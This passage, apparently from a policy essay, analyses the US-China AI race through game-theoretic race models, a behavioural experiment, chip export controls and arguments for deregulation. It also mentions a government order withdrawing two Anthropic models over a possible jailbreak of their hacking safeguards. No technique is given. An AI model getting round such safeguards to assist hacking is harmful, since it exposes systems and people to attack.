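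In the first of these cases, the leader gives up 0.5 of its score for safety, although its lead is only 0.3. It can do this because the follower would also suffer from a disaster and so takes some precautions too. A leader can always take precautions that lower its score by less than its lead, and it can take more if the follower fears disaster more than defeat. The longest delay it can accept, in months, is its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of six months, the low end of Sheehan's estimate for the United States, the leader could accept a delay of six months at an enmity of 1 and a year at 0.5. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing, but a rule that delays a model by a few weeks for testing causes a much shorter delay than either.

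The formula also implies that the race would be safer with a larger lead or less enmity. Amodei hopes chip controls will increase the lead. Making defeat less damaging would reduce enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If every company pledged half the prize to causes it valued as highly as its own victory, the effective enmity would halve, and in the example above a lead of 0.3 would be enough for complete safety.

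Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are drawn at random from a range twice as wide as the capability a team gives up to be completely safe. Their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a 33 percent risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42 percent risk if both teams know both. A team that knows a rival is just behind it also knows that taking many precautions would lose it the lead. Adding a third team when all capabilities are known raises the risk to 53 percent.

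This model assumes premise 3, that safety slows a team down, by subtracting one unit from the team's score for each unit of safety. Armstrong and colleagues vary how much that slowdown matters. When teams differ greatly in skill, cutting corners rarely changes who wins, and the risk falls. A precaution that didn't slow a team down would not reduce its score, so the team would have no reason to leave it out.

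### When racing stops paying

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose between a race to superintelligence and a moratorium. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and that is a reason to check how far the paper's conclusion depends on its assumptions.

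If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ at 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives the frontrunner a 73 percent chance and a lead of 0.2 gives it 88 percent. If a racer wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure that the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that observes the moratorium takes every precaution and creates no risk, but it can still win, so "moratorium" here really means developing as carefully as possible.

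A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B is the risk it accepts divided by σ. If the risk is 0.15 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by about 4.5. In that case, a laggard with a 27 percent chance of winning would have a 62 percent chance if it raced alone.

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. W, the winner's advantage, expresses premise 1 as a number. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing, which is close to what people mean when they call leading in AI a matter of national survival. When W is near 0, the loser gets almost all the winner's benefits, as most countries eventually did with electricity.

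If the frontrunner is pausing, the laggard will pause too when

(1 + C) × risk ≥ W × (1 − exp(−B)) × P.

The left side is the loss from winning dangerously rather than safely, and the right side is the value of the extra chance of winning. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, so that C = 1, and the lead is 0.1. The left side is then 2 × 0.15 = 0.30, and the right side is W × 0.78 × 0.73, or 0.57W. Racing leaves the laggard worse off when W is below about 0.53.

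The frontrunner also has to decide what to do if the laggard races anyway. It will pause even then if

(1 + C) × risk ≥ W × (1 − risk) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P).

With the same numbers, this holds when W is below 0.38. Repeating both calculations for other leads, with C still at 1, gives the following ranges of W.

| Lead of the frontrunner | Both pause | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both race |
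| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (50% chance of winning) | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.77 | never | above 0.77 |
| 0.1 (73%) | below 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.53 | never | above 0.53 |
| 0.2 (88%) | below 0.44 | never | 0.44 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |

All these limits rise in proportion to 1 + C. If a catastrophe were three times as bad as victory is good (C = 3), the limits would double, and the two states would not be bound to race at any of these leads, even at W = 1.

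The same method gives the level of risk at which the laggard will join a moratorium rather than race. With a lead of 0.1 and C = 1, that level is about 14 percent at W = 0.5 and about 36 percent at W = 1. The second figure is so high partly because the model uses a single number to set both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, so taking more risk always makes a racer faster. If the extra danger brought no extra speed, the threshold at W = 1 would be 28 percent.

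Someone who thinks defeat would be fatal can fairly object to the scale, because Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be much worse than victory is good but never let defeat be worse than getting nothing. An official who thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction would set W at 1 + C, and both states would then race at every lead in the table, however large C is. The model therefore can't be used to settle how bad defeat would be, but the sensible policy depends heavily on the answer. With a lead of 0.1 and the same 15 percent risk, it changes from pausing to racing somewhere between W = 0.38 and W = 0.53.

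Slowing the rival would widen the frontrunner's lead. In the table, a larger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause alone but the laggard less willing to join in. The laggard's limit falls from 0.77 to 0.53 and then to 0.44, because a state that is far behind has little chance of winning if it is careful and so gives up little by being reckless.

Whether a larger lead makes the world safer depends on W. At W = 0.8, two states separated by a lead of 0.1 both race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If the lead doubles, the frontrunner pauses and the chance falls to about 6 percent, because only the laggard can then cause a catastrophe, and it wins 38 percent of the time. At W = 0.5, doubling the lead may instead raise the chance from zero to about 6 percent, because the two states could agree to pause at the smaller lead, but the laggard races at the larger one. People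 who think the winner will take nearly everything therefore have good reason to want a bigger lead, provided the United States uses it to slow down. If the stakes are lower, widening the lead with chip controls might prevent an agreement that the two states could otherwise have reached.

Opponents of domestic rules can point out that, in the model, a frontrunner with the larger lead cuts its chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent by pausing. The frontrunner still prefers pausing to racing as long as W is below 0.85, because pausing avoids some of the danger.

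### Races that unfold over time

Both of these models treat the race as a single decision, whereas real developers can watch each other and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they choose to stop for good. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm compares the percentage gain in profits from a little more development with the chance that this development will cause a disaster. If another month would add 2 percent to profits at a 1 percent risk, a firm carries on. Once the risk passes 2 percent, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too.

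If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by that point. A firm that stops knows that its rival will see this, have no further reason to go on, and stop too. The firms need no treaty or regulator, only good information and confidence that the other is rational. But if each firm is slow to learn what the other has done, one that stops may fall far behind before its rival reacts. The firms can then keep racing until disaster, which in the model is certain to happen eventually. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, whatever the danger.

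Premise 4 of the two-option argument, that the rival will not slow down, can thus become true because firms believe it. Two firms that would both prefer to stop may race to disaster because neither believes the other wants to stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate, a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may be tempted to wait and stop second.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the firms vary their speed and restart after a pause. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the maximum speed of AI development. A disaster is possible only when AI is ahead of safety research. Pacing means keeping the two level. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α (alpha) and shrink with its rival's at a rate β (beta).

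What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single rate of risk:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race, because the growth they would give up by pacing is worth more to them than the safety.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable. Even a firm whose rival never slows would gain from a short spell of pacing.
- Between the two, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

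In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. A firm earns 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both firms pace forever and 0.34 if both race. But a firm that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns slightly less than if it had raced too, so neither firm can bring about the better outcome alone. If safety research moved at nine tenths of the maximum speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms would pace at much lower levels of risk. Funding safety research might therefore slow a race as well as make its products safer.

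Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company could appear to be pacing while it raced in private. If it can hide its progress for a period L, it gains a lead of L × (1 − g). With safety research at half speed (g = 0.5), six months of secrecy would give it a lead worth three months of full-speed development. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the rival would find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with employee-like access to a company, could shorten the period of secrecy.

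This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to work out how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can also see that its rival has slowed and slow down too. This is closer to the situation of AI companies, which release new models every few months.

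In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) numerically models a race among American companies from AI that automates the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of every lab. Gan compares racing with a common rule that requires all labs to use the same share, chosen to maximise their joint value.

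| | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four labs racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it reduces the cumulative danger by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from the ordinary preference for earlier profits, 0.5 from each lab counting only its own third of the shared danger, and the remaining 7.5 from the fear of losing the prize.

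A single company that slows down achieves much less. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 57 percent. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also helps only partly. If every lab spent 25 percent of its compute on safety rather than 5 percent, the labs would also race faster, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. Gan expects that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

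These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a much smaller reduction in absolute terms. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing speed. Gan assumed that speed and chose the strength of the competition to match it, so the results are not independent evidence that competition makes labs race this fast.

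The common rule without a limit on delay is also close to a halt, since it leaves only 0.06 percent of compute for making AI more capable. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to actual proposals and removes somewhat less than half of the risk. Delay helps in the model only because safety researchers learn something useful each month. If they learned nothing, delay would increase the risk by keeping dangerous systems in use for longer.

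Gan's model has three American labs and no Chinese ones, and the labs still race. If the model is even roughly right, competition with China is not needed to explain why American companies hurry, and slowing China would not by itself make them careful. That would fit Coxon's view that the race among American companies is as dangerous as the one between countries.

### How people behave in an experimental race

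Firms and governments may not act as game theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play a simple race for money, each running a company that competed with the other's. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2.

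A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the game, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of losing the prize was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time in both groups. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 percent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

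The clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. Participants who had played safe in one round had about 80 percent higher odds of making an unsafe choice in the next if their opponent had just made one. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that raises the probability of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 65 percent.

Falling behind had a smaller effect. When both players had chosen the safe option in the previous round, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent. A participant who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing the unsafe option would have a 57 percent chance when one step behind. This suggests slowing a rival could make it less careful, as Roussel and colleagues' model also implies.

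The evidence for this second effect is weak, despite the paper's title. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each person's first-round choice (p = 0.113). It also reverses after a participant's own unsafe choice, when being behind went with somewhat safer play. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. The finding about imitation is much stronger, and it raises a different worry about racing, that visible recklessness by one side may spread to the other.

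The experiment also differs from an AI race in who bears the danger. Only a reckless winner could lose money, whereas an AI catastrophe could destroy both sides. A laggard that would share in the disaster might be more careful than the participants were. It might also be too far behind for its choices to matter much. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a follower whose rival has a large enough lead cannot win no matter how much safety it gives up. Export controls are worrying when the rival is far enough behind to gamble on safety but close enough for the gamble to succeed, and China may be in that position.

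### What the models leave out

Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single player, while Gan models several companies and no foreign country. The actual race has several companies in each of two countries, and none of these models combines competition between companies with competition between countries. This matters because the number of competitors affects the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, firms will race to build AGI even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In their model, splitting an industry's resources among more firms also shifts those resources from safety towards speed. A government that wanted a safer race might therefore prefer a few large companies, which would conflict with its usual aims in competition policy.

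Most of this work also leaves out copying. Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues fix the lead at the start, but a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers through distillation and leaks. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so the labs lose their reason to race and slow to the pace of the common rule. Copying between the United States and China might weaken the incentive to race in the same way, though it would also shrink the lead that gives the leader time for safety. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, so its result does not cover this case.

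The players in these models also agree on how dangerous the technology is, but governments do not. Trump has said the main dangers will not happen. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms race when the risk is low, however well they can monitor each other, and a government that believes the risk is low would presumably race too. If only one of Washington and Beijing feared loss of control, each would misjudge what the other was likely to do. Roussel and colleagues suggest differing beliefs as a topic for later work.

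They also leave out the option to keep developing AI but with more precautions, which matters a great deal for regulation. The states in their model can only race or take every precaution. They expect this third option to be rational in a narrow range of circumstances, but they have not calculated the range. Armstrong and colleagues' model allows intermediate levels of safety, and in it a leader that knows the size of its lead always takes some precautions, however small that lead is.

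## Slowing the rival through export controls

Washington tries to hold China back mainly by denying it chips. Developers train frontier models on huge numbers of specialised processors, most of which Nvidia designs and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures. GPT-4 needed about 25,000 of them in 2023, and a single model might need millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

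Supporters expect export controls to lengthen the American lead by limiting Chinese companies' compute. Without the best chips, those companies would run fewer experiments and finish each new model later. American developers could then hold a model back for testing and still be first. CNAS (2025) expects a compute lead to reinforce itself, because the country with more compute can run more of the experiments that make training more efficient.

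### What a compute gap is worth in months

A lead in compute becomes a lead in months because training gets cheaper over time. An older forecast by CNAS held that better chips and methods would cut the cost of training a model of any given ability about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. If both countries benefit equally, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute can afford the leader's current model one year later. More generally,

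lag in years = log R / log 4,

where R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. A ratio of seven to one gives a lag of about 17 months, and nine to one gives 19. Doubling the ratio adds only six months, however large it was before.

This calculation is rough. Controls deny China the better chips that account for part of the fall in costs, which should lengthen the lag, while distillation and leaks shorten it. China can also concentrate its compute on its best models, since even American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out. But the formula suggests why a very large advantage in chips might produce a lead of only a modest number of months.

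### From the first controls to the rule of November 2026

The Biden administration's controls of October 2022 covered China's whole AI industry, not just its army. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* attributes this breadth to Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion". The policy gives the army access to the best commercial AI, so Washington could not keep chips from the army without keeping them from companies too.

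The first rules were easy to get round. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data and underestimated what a company could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the rules, and DeepSeek used it for the R1 model. The administration changed the thresholds in October 2023. In December 2024 it added 140 companies and other organisations to a trade blacklist.

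The Biden administration's last big measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country and controlled exports of some AI models' weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

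Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia made for China, and later allowed them in limited quantities. On 13 January 2026 it moved the much stronger H200 from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review, according to *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

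On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the administration tightened the controls again. The new rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of buying them. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute, equivalent to only about 760 H200s, to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

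The Commerce Department normally writes export control rules, but its export control bureau, BIS (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump acknowledged that his officials disagreed and said that one of them "wants to have a blowup with China".

### How far ahead the United States is

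By various estimates, the United States has five to nine times as much compute as China. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. In May 2025 RAND put their shares of total compute at 77 and 12 percent, or about six to one, and the Foreign Affairs essay's figures give seven to one. The highest estimate, nine to one, is from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), which the research organisation Forethought published in October. The estimates use different methods, so the gap may not have grown as steadily as they suggest, but none of them implies that China is catching up in compute.

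All four estimates describe the compute that each country already has. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, forecast how much each would add in 2026. It expected American chipmakers to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's best chip at the time, with three quarters going to American users, and Chinese chipmakers to produce the equivalent of 167,000. If no American chips reached China, the United States would add the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s and China 167,000, a ratio of 31 to one.

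That forecast is very sensitive to leaks. If smugglers diverted 4 percent of American output, China would gain the equivalent of about 276,000 B300s, more than its own factories were expected to make, and the ratio would fall to about 11 to one. The think tank also considered sales of the B30A, a chip with half the power of a B300. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* considered sales of the H200.

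| Forecast for chips made in 2026 | US compute for each unit China gets |
| --- | --- |
| No sales to China and no smuggling | 31 |
| No sales, but 4 percent of American output smuggled | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| Nvidia sells the B30A to China | 4.0 or less |
| All American chipmakers sell comparable chips, with the highest sales considered | 0.9 |
| Nvidia sells the H200 in unlimited quantities | 1.2 to 6.7 |

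The December report also revised the first row to between 21 and 49, depending on how much developers can use faster but less precise arithmetic that only the newest chips support. Trump refused to sell the B30A, and far fewer H200s reached China than in the scenarios with unlimited sales, so none of these forecasts describes what happened in 2026.

Estimates of the lead in months rest on expert judgement. Brookings says the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more", and Parrack puts the lead at a few months, which roughly agrees with Sheehan's estimate of six to 18. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025 while the United States kept far more compute. They have not quite caught up, but Heim was right that the best Chinese models could be close despite a large gap in compute.

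Comparing individual companies helps explain this. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. By the formula above, that ratio corresponds to a lead of about 11 months, which is within Sheehan's range. The United States as a whole has a larger advantage, but no single company can use all of the country's compute to train a model.

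China is therefore a close rival in the quality of its best models, but it cannot run nearly as many copies of them.

### Whether the controls explain the gap

The compute gap is the best evidence that controls work, but the United States would probably be ahead in compute without them. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years (Brookings), while the largest American AI infrastructure companies will spend roughly $725 billion in 2026 alone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). With so much less to spend, Chinese companies would buy fewer chips even if exports were unrestricted.

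The forecasts give a rough idea of how much the controls add. Nvidia earned about 26 percent of its revenue in China before 2022. The Institute for Progress used that share to estimate that the American advantage in new compute would be four to one with open sales of the B30A, compared with 11 to one under a leaky ban. If those ratios lasted long enough to apply to all compute, the difference would be worth about nine months under the formula. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, so the same budget buys about five eighths as much. Both organisations think controls matter, but Chinese technology companies also repeatedly call the chip shortage their biggest bottleneck.

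### Smuggling and rented chips

Renting chips in another country has been easier than smuggling them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. The US government left this route open when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

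Bessent criticised Lutnick over Megaspeed, a China-linked Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Megaspeed has come under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China illegally, but says it complies with all applicable laws. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the November rule would affect China much more than blacklisting one company would.

The rule has only just taken effect, and its exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies could be hard to police. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok, but both also develop advanced AI models, so officials will need to know what rented chips are used for as well as who is renting them.

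### Chinese chips and the H200s that Beijing turned away

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. In September 2023 Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, surprised Washington by releasing a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow.

Huawei has struggled to make AI chips in large numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that it would produce only about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even if its factories did much better than most analysts expected. The Institute for Progress cited estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of the AI chips Huawei makes are usable, against perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips are also weaker. According to June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Nvidia's best chips are five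 to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

These figures all come from supporters of export controls, but they are hard to dismiss. They also suggest that the controls on chipmaking equipment, which get less attention, may matter most in the long run because those controls limit what China can make for itself.

Beijing has nonetheless turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by February 2026, according to Kozlowskyj. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Even then, the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and most of each company's allowance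 had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. By the Institute for Progress' conversion rates, the chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as the institute expected all Chinese chipmakers combined to produce in 2026. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China without explaining why.

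Graylin and Rosenwasser see Beijing's reluctance as the clearest sign that China is not sprinting towards AGI, because a country that wanted the best models above all else would take the better chip. That is a fair point against premise 4, the claim that the rival will not slow down by itself. But the requirement to keep most of the chips outside the mainland suggests that Beijing may only want data centres in China to use Chinese chips, while its companies use American ones abroad. If the November rule makes that harder, Beijing may have to choose between self-reliance and better models.

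Beijing has largely shut American chip suppliers out of the Chinese market, which neither side of the American debate expected. The Institute for Progress thought Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips would probably be brief or limited, because Chinese-made chips could not meet demand. Supporters of H200 sales hoped to keep American suppliers in the market.

### Copying and open models

Chip controls do little to stop China from distilling or stealing American models. Parrack thinks the United States has a large and useful advantage in compute, but calls its lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it overnight. Better security at American companies would protect that lead.

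Chinese developers have also made more of their models open, so that anyone can download and adapt them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how often programmers copied language-model code to build on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that use less compute.

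The study finds an association but does not prove that the controls caused either change. Beijing was already promoting open source before 2022, and a company with few chips might publish its models anyway to attract users whose requests it could not process itself.

Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that denying China chips may have sped up the erosion of the American lead. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open models grew from less than 2 percent of usage in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But those figures exclude customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, and they measure popularity, which depends on price as well as ability.

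The controls have probably done more to limit how much AI China can run than to delay its best models. That may be a serious handicap in a war or in economic competition, where the number of AI systems at work matters. But the controls give American developers less time for safety than one would expect from the compute ratio. For someone like Sacks, who wants the world to run on American technology, they could even do more harm than good if they push other countries towards free Chinese models.

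### The order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards against using them for hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's account of the episode, the department had reversed its decision by the beginning of July.

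They concede that officials had a reason to act, since a model that good at hacking could do real harm if its safeguards failed. But the order also applied to American allies and to foreign staff in the United States. Up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American AI companies are foreign-born, and the order barred those who were not citizens from using models they had helped build.

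The next day Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as available without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as a response to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but developing a model takes far longer than a day. The order may have done more lasting damage to trust, because foreign governments and businesses learned that Washington could cut them off overnight.

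*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to judge such an order. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the model, distil it or use a competitor's, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software often cannot.

In Commey's basic example, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld model after 1.05 years on average, and defenders after 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 61 percent chance of having found one and a defender 50 percent. Commey assumed these rates, so the example does not show that withholding models is a mistake. Withholding them could still stop ordinary criminals, who have few alternatives, but an order aimed at China would have the least effect on the people best able to get round it.

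### The risk of conflict

The technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks export controls make AI more dangerous even where they work. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he shares the worry of Rendall and colleagues that fear of a decisive strategic advantage could provoke an attack, perhaps a cyberattack or a military strike on data centres.

He is especially worried about Taiwan. If Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI with Taiwanese chips that China was not allowed to buy, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. Controls also change what each side would lose in a war over Taiwan. The less China depends on Taiwan's best chips, the less it would suffer if the island's chip factories were destroyed.

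Triolo also argues that controls obstruct cooperation on safety. Several leading Chinese AI organisations are on American blacklists, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences, and global safety rules cannot work without China.

Anthropic argues, by contrast, that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States defends its lead in compute. A country that is clearly ahead has less to fear from slowing down, and Washington could also use the controls as a bargaining chip. In some of the race models, however, a rival that is far behind has more reason to take risks.

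The Shenzhen summit gives both sides some support. Tighter controls did not end the talks, since the summit took place three days after Washington announced the new rule. According to the Chinese account, both governments promised more cooperation on AI, though such a promise is much less than an agreement to slow down. But China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), and a pause in Chinese restrictions on exporting critical minerals to the United States was due to expire that month.

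Triolo's warning about Taiwan is harder to test, because the danger he describes would be greatest if AGI seemed close. Belief in premise 1 would create part of that danger even without export controls, but the controls also show Beijing that Washington wants China to come second.

### Who gets to use the extra time

Even if export controls worked perfectly and added a year to the American lead, they would not require American companies to spend any of that year on safety. The controls may also speed up American development. The Institute for Progress notes in its case for controls that when chips are scarce, those that China cannot buy go to customers in the United States and allied countries.

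American companies would also still be racing each other, as in Gan's model. Anthropic might be a year ahead of DeepSeek and only weeks ahead of OpenAI. If it paused for six months, the United States could still be ahead of China, but Anthropic could lose its customers.

The extra time gained from export controls would make AI safer only if American companies agreed to slow down together or the government made them. People who support export controls to gain time for safety therefore also need some form of restraint at home.

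## Racing ahead by holding back regulation

Supporters of racing reject restraint at home. Many of them also doubt that export controls will delay China for long, because they expect it to find other chips, copy American models or get more out of fewer chips. They think the United States can stay ahead only by inventing faster and persuading more of the world to use its inventions, and that heavy regulation makes both harder.

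### The case for acceleration

American Global Strategies argued in May 2026 that attempts to slow China were likely to backfire. China is developing substitutes for American technology, so controls hurt it less each year and hurt American sellers more. The firm would keep narrow controls on a few key technologies, but thinks controls on general-purpose AI "may already have outlived their usefulness". It wants Washington to speed up permits for power stations and data centres, let more foreign science graduates stay, and protect companies' right to train models on copyrighted material. It also wants a pause of five to ten years on state AI rules that conflict with one another.

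The firm was building on the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025 to promote American AI at home and abroad. The firm quotes the plan's central claim, that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is the mild form of premise 1. The firm wants Congress to write the plan into law so that a later president cannot reverse it.

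Some opponents of early regulation base their argument more on uncertainty than on competition with China. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, points to the "option value" of waiting, which lets a regulator learn more before choosing a rule. It also favours giving AI regulations expiry dates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues for leaving judges to adapt existing law one dispute at a time, because forecasts about technology are unreliable and companies can capture the agencies that regulate them.

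These arguments are good where a government can correct its mistakes, but weaker for loss of control over AI, which might be irreversible. If waiting is valuable because it preserves options, that may be a reason to delay releasing a dangerous model as well as to delay regulating it.

### Federal action against state laws

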